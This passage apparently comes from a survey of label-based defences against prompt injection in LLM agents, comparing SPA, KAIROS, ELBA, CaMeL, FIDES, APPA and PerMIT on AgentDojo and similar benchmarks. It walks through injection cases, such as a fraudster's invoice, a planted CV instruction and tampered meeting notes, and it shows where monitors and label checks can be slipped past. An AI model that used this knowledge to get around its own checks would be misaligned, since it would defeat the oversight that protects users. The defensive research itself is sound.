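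| A field of a record | the arrival time added by the company's mail server has level 2, and the email's text has level 0 | one bad field does not lower the rest | someone must label the fields of every tool's results |
| A stored file or memory entry | the saved invoice still has level 0 next week | the label outlasts the session | every save and retrieval must preserve the label |

Labels on single values are reliable when an ordinary program passes the values between tools without showing them to the model. Once a value has passed through the model, the system has to work out its sources. *AgentKernel* (2026) does this for each item an agent may save to memory by identifying the passages that support the item. An attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between passages, and the item may then get too high a label. A session-wide label avoids this error, but *AgentKernel* describes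 it as impractical for interactive agents. Its design leaves this risk in place and uses separate operating-system limits as a second barrier.

Field labels are most useful when a tool also sets a separate minimum level for each input. If a payment tool required level 2 for the account number but only level 0 for the amount, it would accept the register's account number and reject the fraudster's, although the fraudster could still choose the amount. Girrens and Wang suggest both field labels and separate minimums as future work.

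Without labels on stored data, content from a hostile email could return in a later session as a trusted note. *MemLineage* (2026) points out that Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, erases its labels at the end of each run. *MemLineage* attaches the label to the memory entry.

### How AgentDojo tests agents

Researchers often measure the effect of labels with AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated applications for testing agents against prompt injection. Its 97 user tasks cover office work, the messaging service Slack, travel and banking. One banking task, "pay the bill", resembles the invoice example.

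Each area also has several attacker goals, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same area, which gave 629 attack cases in the first version. It hides the attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads during the task.

AgentDojo measures how many tasks the agent completes with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. Ordinary code computes each result by checking the agent's output and the state of the simulated applications. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

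### Checking a plan before it runs

SPA, the design by Girrens and Wang, has a model write a complete plan before any tool runs. An ordinary program then computes the label of every value in the plan. If any tool would receive data below its required level, SPA rejects the plan and runs none of it. For the invoice, the check would go like this:

1. Look up the supplier's account number in the register (level 2).
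2. Read the email (level 0).
3. Have a second model, which has no tools, extract the amount from the email (level 0).
4. Pay the amount to the account. The meet of the inputs is 0 and the tool requires 2, so SPA rejects the plan.

The planning model never receives the email, so instructions hidden in it cannot change the steps. The label check is still needed to stop a false amount from reaching the payment tool. SPA also applies Fenton's program-counter label to decisions. If a plan pays only when the email contains the word "approved", every step inside that branch has level 0, even if its inputs come from the register.

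SPA keeps labels from one request to the next. It stores each result's value and label along with a description, and shows later planners only the description. If a user asks the agent to save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday, Tuesday's plan can retrieve the invoice, but the invoice keeps its old label, so the payment fails the check.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA with GPT-5.4-nano on AgentDojo's 97 tasks and on 949 attack cases from a newer version of the benchmark. The attacker knew which tools each task needed. Without label checks, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks and four attacks succeeded. With the checks, it completed 29.0% and no attacks succeeded.

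All four successful attacks involved the same banking task. Three sent money to the attacker and one changed a password. Planning before reading had therefore already stopped almost every attack, and the labels stopped the rest, but with a serious drawback. AgentDojo's attacks are mostly attempts to give the agent new instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how often labels would catch a false account number that came without instructions.

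To test stored data, Girrens and Wang split each task into two to five successive requests. The label checks reduced task completion from 62.5% to 35.3% and attack success from 0.3% to 0.2%. Two of the attacks recorded as successful with the checks on were scoring errors, in which SPA had rejected the plan. With the checks on, SPA retrieved an earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where one was available. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that these attacks are a weak test of data that turns harmful in a later request.

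### Labelling everything the agent writes

SPA has to control how the agent plans, which is impossible with a closed commercial product. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that nobody can inspect or modify. It runs the agent inside a virtual machine and checks the files and network requests that cross the machine's boundary. A script the agent writes has to pass the same checks as an ordinary tool call.

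The monitor cannot track how the agent uses what it reads to produce what it writes, so every location the agent writes to inherits the merged labels of everything the agent read before the write. If the agent reads the fraudster's email and then saves a note about payments, the note is untrusted, even if it mentions only the register. Biba's low-water mark for objects works similarly.

KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues, checks the values that steer an action, such as a recipient, a web address or a command, against values that the agent received from trusted sources. It ignores only differences in capitalization and spacing. Hempel and colleagues do not apply this rule to every action because it would hold up nearly everything after the first untrusted read. A payment would match if it went to the register's account number but not if it went to the fraudster's.

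KAIROS holds most unmatched actions until a person or a second language model decides whether to release them, and the agent keeps working in the meantime. Releasing an action is an endorsement. The second model reads some of the untrusted text, so it can be deceived, but it cannot release anything that the operator's rules forbid.

Matching values is weaker than a context label because it does not take into account why the agent acts. If a hidden line told the agent to pay the real supplier twice, the payment would use only a trusted account number, so the check would pass. Hempel and colleagues exclude attacks that influence only the agent's decisions, and they assume that the agent does not deliberately disguise values.

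With GPT-4.1 as the agent, KAIROS reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 85.1% of tasks with KAIROS and 82.7% unprotected. When KAIROS refused every unmatched action instead of holding it, completion fell to 42.7% and attack success did not measurably change.

Results were worse on two harder benchmarks. On 60 open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%. When an attacker rewrote each injection over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an unprotected agent. The remaining successful attacks exploited tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. Hempel and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They also used simulated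 tools, so the benchmarks did not test the virtual machine itself.

### Lowering a model's privilege to that of its source

In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) apply the low-water mark directly, citing Biba. They hold that when a model reads untrusted data, its privilege should fall to that of the data's source. In their system, ELBA, the model acts by writing short Haskell programs, which a compiler checks before they run. An existing Haskell library keeps a "current label" that covers everything the program has read.

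The labels are the disjunction category labels described earlier, which name sources instead of using numbers. After a program fetches a page from a website, the program's integrity is no higher than the website's, so trying to write somewhere that requires the user's integrity causes an error.

A model can also pass untrusted text to a second model call that has its own current label. This lowers the second call's label but not the first model's. The second call keeps its tools, but the library checks each use against the lowered label. The second call's answer comes back sealed, and the first model loses privilege only if it opens the answer.

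Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. With labels enforced and no attack, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, while CaMeL completed 4 to 6. CaMeL has the model write its whole program before reading any data.

All four models resisted every standard attack even without labels, so those attacks could not show whether the labels worked. Zhou and colleagues therefore changed ELBA so that any model call that read an injection received only the attacker's text as instructions. In 735 runs per model, 16–42% of these forced attacks succeeded without labels, and none succeeded with them. Task completion under attack fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. This is the most informative of the three security tests because it measures what the labels prevent once a model has been fooled.

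The three evaluations used different models and tasks, so their scores can't be compared directly, but strict enforcement reduced task completion by a similar amount in each. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The KAIROS row compares an unprotected agent with the version that refuses every unmatched action.

| System | Without label checks | With strict checks | Relative loss |
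|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | 53.0% | 29.0% | 45% |
| KAIROS | 82.7% | 42.7% | 48% |
| ELBA with Claude Opus 4.7 | 18 of 21 | 10 of 21 | 44% |

### Where the labels come from

All three systems label data by the channel it arrived through and ignore claims in the text itself. An email headed "verified by Finance" still has level 0, because a fraudster can type those words. A model's opinion that the email looks genuine also has level 0, because the model formed it after reading the email.

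People therefore have to set the labels in advance. The operator of KAIROS lists trusted files and parties in a short policy, and the monitor treats everything else as untrusted. In SPA, whoever deploys the agent sets the trust level each tool requires and a maximum trust level for its results, so a web search can return untrusted data even when the query came from the user. ELBA's function for fetching web pages labels each page with the name of its website.

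A labelling mistake makes every later calculation unreliable. If an administrator gives the shared inbox level 2, the fraudster's invoice also gets level 2 and the payment passes the check.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 commercial and open-source agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen asked users to approve actions as they came up, but none let users label data by trust. Wang and colleagues argue that labels require users to think about the origins of data in an unfamiliar way. This objection applies less to SPA, KAIROS and ELBA, which leave the labels to developers and operators, who still have to classify every tool and source an agent might use.

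## Keeping an agent useful after it reads untrusted data

The accounts agent has to read the invoice to learn the amount due, but can no longer pay anyone after reading it. Some designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, or by reading it only in a temporary copy of the session. Others discount text that made no difference to the result, or plan the work so that people have to approve fewer steps.

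### Why more reading does not help

*APPA* proves that an agent cannot regain access to a tool by reading more trustworthy data. Suppose the context label t is below the level r that the tool requires. Reading an item with label d changes the context label to t ⊓ d, and t ⊓ d ≤ t < r, so the tool stays unavailable however trustworthy the new item is. In the case of the refused payment, the invoice has lowered the context label to 0. Reading better evidence, such as the company's register or the supplier's signed contract, would not raise it, since 0 ⊓ 2 is still 0.

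Once data has a label, a blocked call can go through only if someone with authority approves that one call or a trusted program replaces the data with a version that has a higher label. Otherwise, the agent has to keep the label from dropping to begin with. Because there are finitely many labels, APPA's enforcement layer can search all the permitted repairs and report which would work, or that none would.

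### Two models with different jobs

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. Its answers go into named slots, such as `$email-summary-1`, and the privileged model can pass a slot to a tool without seeing the contents. The privileged model's context therefore keeps its high label, and an instruction hidden in an email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot act on it.

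Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this pattern. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. If someone has tampered with the notes, the model may return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there.

DeepMind's own system, CaMeL, closes the gap by labelling the values. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program would take the same four steps as SPA's plan.

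CaMeL's interpreter runs the program and attaches capabilities to each value, which record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the inputs and their capabilities and allows or denies the call. An injection that reaches the quarantined model can therefore change only the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) points out. A policy can also treat each input separately, for example by requiring the account number to come from the register but accepting an amount from the email.

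The design assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that someone has written good policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that writing and maintaining policies burdens users. Willison adds that people who face constant approval requests may start saying yes to everything.

The planning model also has to write code that handles a tool's result before seeing it, so it must know the result's format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions do not include these formats. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes adding them as a modest, one-time job.

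### Hiding only what would lower the label

FIDES, by Costa and colleagues, lets its planning model see any part of a tool's result that would not lower the context label, and hides the rest in variables. When the accounts agent opens the email, the planner might see the arrival time added by the company's mail server, with a variable name in place of the message. It then has three options:

- pass the variable to a tool unread, so that the call keeps the planner's high label while the input keeps its own low one
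- have a quarantined model answer a question about the variable, which stores the answer in a new variable
- inspect the variable, which brings the text into the context and lowers the context label

The option to inspect lets FIDES change its plan in response to what it reads, at the price of losing access to some tools.

The planner can also fix the form of a quarantined model's answer, such as yes or no, one item from a list, or free text. FIDES makes this form part of the answer's label. Suppose a user asks the agent to create a calendar event if any of three emails requests a meeting. The agent can proceed as follows:

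1. It stores the emails in a variable.
2. The quarantined model answers yes or no to whether they contain a request.
3. The planner inspects that answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into another variable.
5. The planner passes the details to the calendar tool unread.

After step 3 the context contains one untrusted word, so a strict rule would block the calendar tool. Costa and colleagues suggest a looser rule that accepts untrusted yes-or-no answers, a form of endorsement, because one bit is unlikely to carry an injection.

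### FIDES and CaMeL on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in May 2025, using GPT-4o. The basic agent in the table has a single context label and hides nothing. The first four columns show the percentage of tasks completed without an attack, and the last shows the number of successful attacks, after the team removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
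|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES, no label checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

With checks on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic agent's on average. It did worse on travel tasks, where policy allows many of the tools to run in an untrusted context and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the average lead grew to 16 points.

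Without checks, the planner could inspect a variable and act on what it read, and 21 attacks succeeded. The guarantee therefore comes from the checks, while hiding text reduces how much they limit what the agent can do.

Hiding text can also lead to poorly informed decisions. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if a transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see each transaction's amount and date, but its description was hidden in a variable. The planner judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. The context label was still high, so the call broke no rule.

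These results say nothing about the looser rule for short answers, because Costa and colleagues left fixed answer forms out of the evaluation.

Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the AgentDojo results as showing that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Garby and colleagues (2026) report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its success on the banking tasks. Banking is a hard case for any design that hides data, because the right actions in seven of the 16 tasks depend on what the agent reads, by Costa and colleagues' classification.

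### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

AgentDojo favours agents that plan first. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to adapt its plan along the way. All 60 tasks in their own benchmark, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, require an agent to do so. Each task also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that tells the customer to log in first.

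CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, and no attack succeeded. An unprotected agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks, but 37.8% of attacks succeeded. Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's failure to its fixed program, which can branch only for situations the planning model foresaw. DRIFT, a defence that also plans first but can revise its plan, completed 30.0% of the tasks with GPT-4o, and 0.8% of attacks succeeded.

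The zero may overstate the problem. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of applications. Li and colleagues also instructed agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but CaMeL can use that confirmation to handle a value that its policies do not trust. Better policies still would not help a fixed program follow a login request that the planner had no information about.

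### FIDES in Microsoft's software

Microsoft includes FIDES as an experimental feature, currently only in Python, of Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. By default, FIDES hides untrusted tool results from the main model and treats any result without a label as untrusted. Developers mark the tools that must not run once untrusted data is in the context. When a call breaks a rule, the toolkit either blocks it or asks the user to approve it. Developers can also switch enforcement off and use the log to see what the rules would have blocked.

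The quarantined model answers one question at a time. Microsoft describes the approval requests as coarse because they do not show users everything the labels record.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a second experiment, in the coding assistant GitHub Copilot CLI. The assistant keeps a context label, but its rules do not yet cover every tool. It gets its labels from a GitHub server that marks files and issues as untrusted if they come from public repositories and trusted if they come from private ones. Trusting private repositories is safe only if a company controls what its staff copy into them, since text pasted from a public bug report would be marked trusted.

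### Reading in a disposable branch

APPA works with an ordinary agent and does not need a permanent second model. When the agent has to read something untrusted, it can start a branch, a temporary copy of the session that begins with the conversation so far and the parent session's current label. If the branch began with a fresh label, it could leak secrets that the parent had already read. As the branch reads, its own label falls but the parent's does not.

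Each APPA label pairs the set of people allowed to read the data with a trust level. A smaller set of readers ranks lower, so APPA takes the greatest lower bound for both secrecy and trust.

If the agent abandons the branch, the parent's label does not change. If the branch returns a value with a lower label and the parent accepts it, the parent's label falls to the meet of the two labels, as if the parent had read the value directly. The branch can also return an answer in a fixed form. Before the branch reads anything, the parent specifies the fields it wants, which can be a yes or no, a number within limits or an item from a list, for example, but not free text. An ordinary program checks that the answer fits the form, and only the answer reaches the parent. The answer remains untrusted unless whoever deploys the agent decides that such answers count as trusted.

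Abandoning a branch does not undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email. APPA keeps the record of completed actions outside the branch, so a rule like "send this only once" still works.

APPA also calculates the label that a call would produce before allowing the call. One of its test tools reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer in a single step. Before the call, the agent has read nothing confidential, so a check of its current label would pass, and the packet would leave the company before the label changed. APPA first takes the meet of the current label and the packet's declared label:

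({staff, outsiders}, trusted) ⊓ ({staff}, trusted) = ({staff}, trusted)

The lawyer is not among the remaining readers, so APPA refuses the call. When APPA allows a call, it also checks the result, in case it doesn't match the tool's description.

If someone approves a call that APPA would otherwise refuse, the approval covers only that exact call and leaves the labels unchanged, so the agent gains no lasting privilege.

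### How well branches work

The evaluation of APPA covers 6,600 runs with three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash). In half of the runs, an extra instruction encouraged the model to obey commands it found in data. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA's full protection on. The table gives the range of results across models and instructions.

| Protection | AgentThreatBench: tasks completed | AgentThreatBench: attacks succeeded | Bench-Corp: tasks completed | Bench-Corp: attacks succeeded |
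|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83–98% | 12–67% | 88–93% | 30–38% |
| APPA | 64–77% | 0% | 87–91% | 0% |
| FIDES, as configured by APPA's developers | 24–74% | 0–31% | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The comparison is weak evidence against FIDES. APPA's developers designed Bench-Corp's 20 office tasks to exercise APPA's mechanisms, and the FIDES policies they wrote left out several rules that the tasks depend on, such as exactly who may receive a message. AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, already existed, so it gives a better idea of how much APPA reduces task completion. On that benchmark, the completion rate with APPA was 14 to 28 percentage points lower than for the same model without protection. Part of that loss comes from the scoring, because in three tasks a correct answer in a fixed form usually failed for lacking the exact phrase that the scoring program looked for.

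A further test with GPT-5.6 Luna on Bench-Corp measured how much the repairs contribute. The agent completed 88% of the tasks with everything on, 56.5% without branches, and 35% without the suggested repairs. No attack succeeded in either of the reduced setups, so blocking alone was enough to stop these attacks, while the repairs accounted for much of the agent's task completion. All these figures come from repeated runs of the same 44 tasks, so they are less informative than the same number of runs on different tasks would be.

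APPA's developers did not use AgentDojo, because GPT-5.6 Luna resisted its injections in all 160 of their unprotected office runs. The attack counts for GPT-4o above are therefore weak evidence of how often those attacks would fool a recent model. AgentDojo's tasks also tend to end soon after the agent reads the untrusted data, so they cannot test whether a branch keeps the agent able to do later work.

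### A well-formed answer can be false

An answer that passes a strict check of its form can still be false, because the check only limits how much an attacker can say. In one of Willison's examples, CaMeL's quarantined model must return a valid email address, and an attacker's address would pass that check. Similarly, a British sort code and account number have 14 digits in total, or about 47 bits, which is too little for a persuasive message but enough to identify any account in the country.

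Even a one-bit answer can be dangerous if the agent relies on it. If a "yes" releases a payment, a fraudster only has to make the answer "yes". Short answers also add up, since an agent that asks 50 yes-or-no questions about an email can receive up to 50 bits chosen by the email's author.

The systems differ in how they treat such answers. Microsoft's toolkit labels all output from the quarantined model untrusted, whatever its form. The research version of FIDES lets a policy accept short answers. *APPA* warns that a compromised branch can return any false value that fits the form. In its tests with stored memories, these answers had their own trust level, which let the agent show them to the user but was too low for writing to memory.

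Designers can also choose the permitted answers so that a false one does little harm. In APPA's email-sorting tasks, the agent could mark a message as normal or spam but not as important, so the text of an email could not raise its priority. If the accounts agent takes only the amount from a branch, a false answer leads it to overpay the real supplier, which is easier to correct than a payment to a fraudster.

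### Discounting text that made no difference

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, let the model read everything and then work out which documents the answer needed. In the trust order, their method works like this:

1. The model answers using all the documents.
2. The system picks a higher trust label and sets aside every document below it.
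3. It measures how well the model predicts the original answer from the remaining documents. If the score drops by no more than a chosen tolerance, the answer did not need the others.
4. It repeats this with higher labels until the score drops too far.
5. The model answers again using only the documents that passed, and the new answer gets their label.

Suppose the accounts agent has read both the register and the invoice, and the user asks for the supplier's registered account number. The model can predict that answer just as well without the invoice, so the answer gets trust level 2 instead of 0. If the user asks for the amount due, the answer depends on the invoice, so its trust level stays at 0. The method recovers trust lost to irrelevant text, but it cannot raise the trust level of a payment that depends on the invoice.

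The second answer matters for security because the model writes it without seeing the invoice, whereas a false number planted in the invoice might appear in the first. The method assumes that the documents' own labels are correct. Siddiqui and colleagues prove that it finds every best label if adding documents never makes the model's predictions worse, but real models sometimes violate this assumption. Across three datasets, the method found the exact label in at least 75% of cases and raised the label in at least half.

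*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer technique that estimates influence directly. It makes small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measures how far the output shifts. In the paper's example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction's estimated influence on the recommendation is 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria. On several benchmarks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows, and estimates from small models also worked for much larger ones.

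Štorek and colleagues gave a computer-checked proof that their measure does not underestimate influence for sufficiently small changes around a given prompt. But an attacker can rewrite the whole email, so a low estimate does not guarantee that a different email would have left the output unchanged. Unlike the method of Siddiqui and colleagues, an estimate alone also does not remove the untrusted text's influence from the answer.

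### Planning for fewer approvals

Some tasks need a person's decision under any design, so Kolluri and colleagues tried to reduce how often an agent has to ask. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES with a planner that has access to the labels and each tool's policy. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must explain why it needs the text and list the tool calls it plans to make afterwards. This discourages the planner from lowering its own label by reading text it could have passed along unread.

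When Prudentia needs to read untrusted text, it can ask the user to endorse the text or read it without endorsement. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a restricted tool. If the user endorses the email, the agent can do all ten without asking again; otherwise, it needs ten separate approvals. But if no restricted action follows, asking for endorsement wastes the user's time.

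Kolluri and colleagues measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed without any approval. Using o3-mini, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Basic agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Basic agent with label checks | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed 73.2% of the tasks and FIDES completed 75.7%. Prudentia needed an average of 19.2 approvals per run of the benchmark for the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed 36.8. On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. The users' tasks in WASP were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading untrusted text.

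The approval counts come from runs without attacks, and Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. That assumption is harder to defend when people endorse a whole email than when they approve single actions. If an attacker has added an eleventh item to the to-do list, a user who approves each call will see the call for that item on its own. A user who endorses the email has to notice the item in the text, and if they miss it, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

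## Re-certification by one party or several

A user who endorses an email makes a personal decision to raise its trust label. Organisations vouch for data more routinely through re-certification, which means issuing existing data again under a new signature, attestation or check. For example, a server signs a document before forwarding it, a clerk checks a figure, or a partner company issues its own copy of a record. A system then has to assign a trust label to the re-certified data.

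### Three rules for re-certified data

Suppose the user of the accounts agent, whose instructions have level 3, signs the emailed invoice, which has level 0. A system could label the signed invoice by one of three rules:

- Adopt the certifier's level, which gives 3.
- Take the meet of the two levels, which gives 0.
- Endorse up to a stated ceiling. The policy declares in advance how far this kind of check can raise data. With a ceiling of 2, the invoice gets level 2.

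If x is the data's level, c is the certifier's level and k is the ceiling, the third rule gives x ⊔ (c ⊓ k). The table shows the results of the rules in three cases.

| Data | Certifier | Adopt | Meet | Ceiling of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Adopting the certifier's level is the most dangerous rule. If the company's mail server signs everything it forwards with a level 3 key, every stranger's email reaches level 3 even though no one has endorsed it.

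The meet is the right rule for automatic steps like this one, because the original author still influenced the data and a certifier that issues its own copy could have changed it. But under this rule, even a real check doesn't raise the trust level. If a clerk calls the supplier and confirms the account number, the number's trust level stays at 0.

The ceiling rule is a form of endorsement, and the ceiling should depend on what the certifier checked. A virus scan gives no evidence that an account number is correct, while a call to the supplier might justify level 2. Labels that are sets of checks record this directly, because certification adds only the check that the certifier performed. A signature turns {scanned} into {signed, scanned} but cannot add "reviewed". In the last row of the table, the ceiling rule keeps the record at level 2, which is safe only if the certifier signed the original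 and did not replace it.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature shows that the holder of a certain key issued the data and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show what influenced the issuer. Suppose a supplier's billing agent reads a fraudster's email, changes the account number on an invoice and signs it. The signature is valid, but the money will go to the fraudster.

Li and Xia (2026), in *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries*, describe this problem from the recipient's side. A company authorises an agent to renew a cloud service, and the agent sends a request to the provider. The provider can verify who sent the request, but it cannot see the employee's original instruction, the limits on the agent, or whether text the agent retrieved changed the task. The company can supply a log, but it also controls the log, so the provider would be relying on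 the company's own account of what happened.

Li and Xia therefore distinguish several things that a valid signature can seem to prove. Authenticity concerns who issued a record, and integrity concerns whether anyone has changed it since. Neither establishes that the recorded events happened, that the record is complete, or that the evidence is enough for the recipient's decision. Their "integrity" is narrower than integrity in a lattice model. The supplier's signed invoice has integrity in their sense, but an accurate trust label for its account number would be 0.

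Li and Xia propose sending a set of separately signed statements with each request. One might state what the agent was authorised to do, another what it did, and a third whether anyone has since revoked the authority. Since each statement names its issuer, a recipient could label each one separately instead of giving the whole set a single label. The proposal is a conceptual design that they have not built or tested.

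Attestations of an agent's abilities have a similar limit. Agents that offer services to other agents publish lists of their skills, and an unreliable agent can publish the same list as a reliable one. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, proposes that independent attesters test agents and sign the results. Each attester would publish the test and a full transcript so that anyone could repeat the test and expose a false report.

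Mittal acknowledges that an attester could still collude with a provider for a while, or choose tests that favour the provider. A provider could also replace the model without changing its advertisement. Attestations would therefore expire after a set time, and a new model version would cancel them.

Even an honest, current attestation describes average performance on a test, not where a particular answer came from. An agent that summarises 91% of contracts correctly may still follow an instruction hidden in the next one. In Biba's terms, an attestation can justify a program's starting integrity level, but the output's level is still the meet of that level and the levels of everything the program reads.

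Reliability also combines differently from trust. In Mittal's example, three agents work in a chain and each is right 85% of the time, so the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85³). The meet of equal labels stays the same however long the chain is, because it is not an estimate of the chance of error.

### Casts and ceilings in APPA

Some data arrives with no label, for example because a company has not yet described one of its tools. Microsoft's toolkit treats such data as untrusted. *APPA* treats the label as unknown and does not place "unknown" in the order. The enforcement layer keeps an established label, based on the labelled data the agent has read, and a list of the unlabelled sources. The agent can continue until it calls a tool that requires a certain trust level.

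At that point, the enforcement layer runs a *cast*, a registered check that assigns a label to an unlabelled source. Whoever deploys the agent declares a ceiling for each cast in advance. The process has four steps:

1. The cast examines the source and returns a label, λ.
2. The enforcement layer rejects λ unless it is at or below the cast's ceiling.
3. The established label L becomes L ⊓ λ.
4. If no cast applies, or the cast fails, the enforcement layer refuses the call.

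Suppose the accounts agent has read the register, so its established label is 2. It then reads an unlabelled document and requests a payment, which requires level 2. A cast with a ceiling of 1 cannot let the payment through, because the result would be at most 2 ⊓ 1 = 1. A cast with a ceiling of 2 can let it through by returning 2. If the agent had also read a stranger's email, its established label would be 0, and no cast could let the payment through, since 0 ⊓ 2 = 0.

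APPA therefore uses both a ceiling and a meet. A cast fills in a missing label but cannot raise an existing one, so it cannot endorse the emailed invoice. Only a registered sanitiser can raise the trust of labelled data. It computes a cleaned replacement and has its own limits on the labels it may accept and produce.

*APPA* proves a "no-laundering" proposition about casts. If casts with ceilings k₁ to kₙ run in any order, the final label satisfies

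final label ≤ L ⊓ k₁ ⊓ … ⊓ kₙ

This follows because each cast's label is at or below its ceiling, and each meet lowers the established label or leaves it unchanged.

This inequality does not show that the casts are correct. The proposition's second part compares them with a complete labelling, in which someone has labelled every source in advance. It adds the assumption that every cast is sound, meaning that it never returns a higher label than the complete labelling would give. Under this assumption, any call that passes with casts would also pass with the complete labelling.

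Without soundness, a cast with a ceiling of 2 might misclassify a stranger's document as a company record, return 2 and let the payment through. The ceiling limits the size of such an error, so an unreliable cast, such as a language model that guesses where documents came from, should have a low ceiling.

### Why extra signatures do not raise a meet

The meet of a level with itself is the same level, so signatures from ten clerks at level 2 add no more trust than a signature from one. Unlike levels on a single scale, FLAM's joint labels can represent the added trust when several named parties vouch for the data.

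If the number of parties vouching for data is to affect its trust level, the system needs a separate rule for who may vouch, how many must do so and what trust level the data then receives. TMA-NM, a design for agent memory, requires two parties. PerMIT, another such design, lets the community choose a larger number and adds a procedure for disputes.

### PerMIT's confirmation gate

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) protects the memory an agent keeps between sessions. It follows Willison's Dual LLM pattern, with a protected model in the privileged role and a quarantined model that reads the untrusted memory. Everything a tool returns enters memory as untrusted, and the protected model can refer to it only by a handle, a name that reveals nothing about the contents.

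Suppose the accounts agent needs the amount from an invoice it saved last week. It passes the handle to the payment tool, which triggers the confirmation gate. The gate displays the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. The user, or a model acting as verifier, then accepts or rejects the value. Accepting it creates a new copy that is trusted for the payment tool, while the original stays untrusted. The agent can use the copy with the payment tool again without asking.

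Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this design:

- *Action Integrity*: every value that reaches a sensitive tool is either one the user typed or one the user accepted, character for character, for that tool.
- *Reasoning Integrity*: take two runs with the same user input and the same random choices but different untrusted memory. If the displays and the decisions are the same in both runs, the protected model behaves the same way in both.

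The second theorem is a form of noninterference with one deliberate exception, which is that untrusted memory can influence the agent through what PerMIT displays for review. The proof assistant Lean checked both theorems for a single user, but the results for shared memory are proved only on paper.

The theorems do not cover the quality of the decisions. Jiang and colleagues explain that trust in PerMIT refers to origin and authorisation, "not factual correctness". Each approval covers one value and one tool, not a whole transaction. If a user accepts an account number for one payment and an amount for another, the agent can later pay that amount to that account without asking.

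### Promotion by many users

PerMIT also lets users share entries, and it signs and logs each confirmation of a shared entry. Once N users have accepted the same entry for the same tool, the entry becomes "community-confirmed", and others can use it with that tool without confirming it themselves. Only a user's first logged decision on the exact text counts. The N users must come from several pools, such as different organisations, and each pool can supply only a limited share of them.

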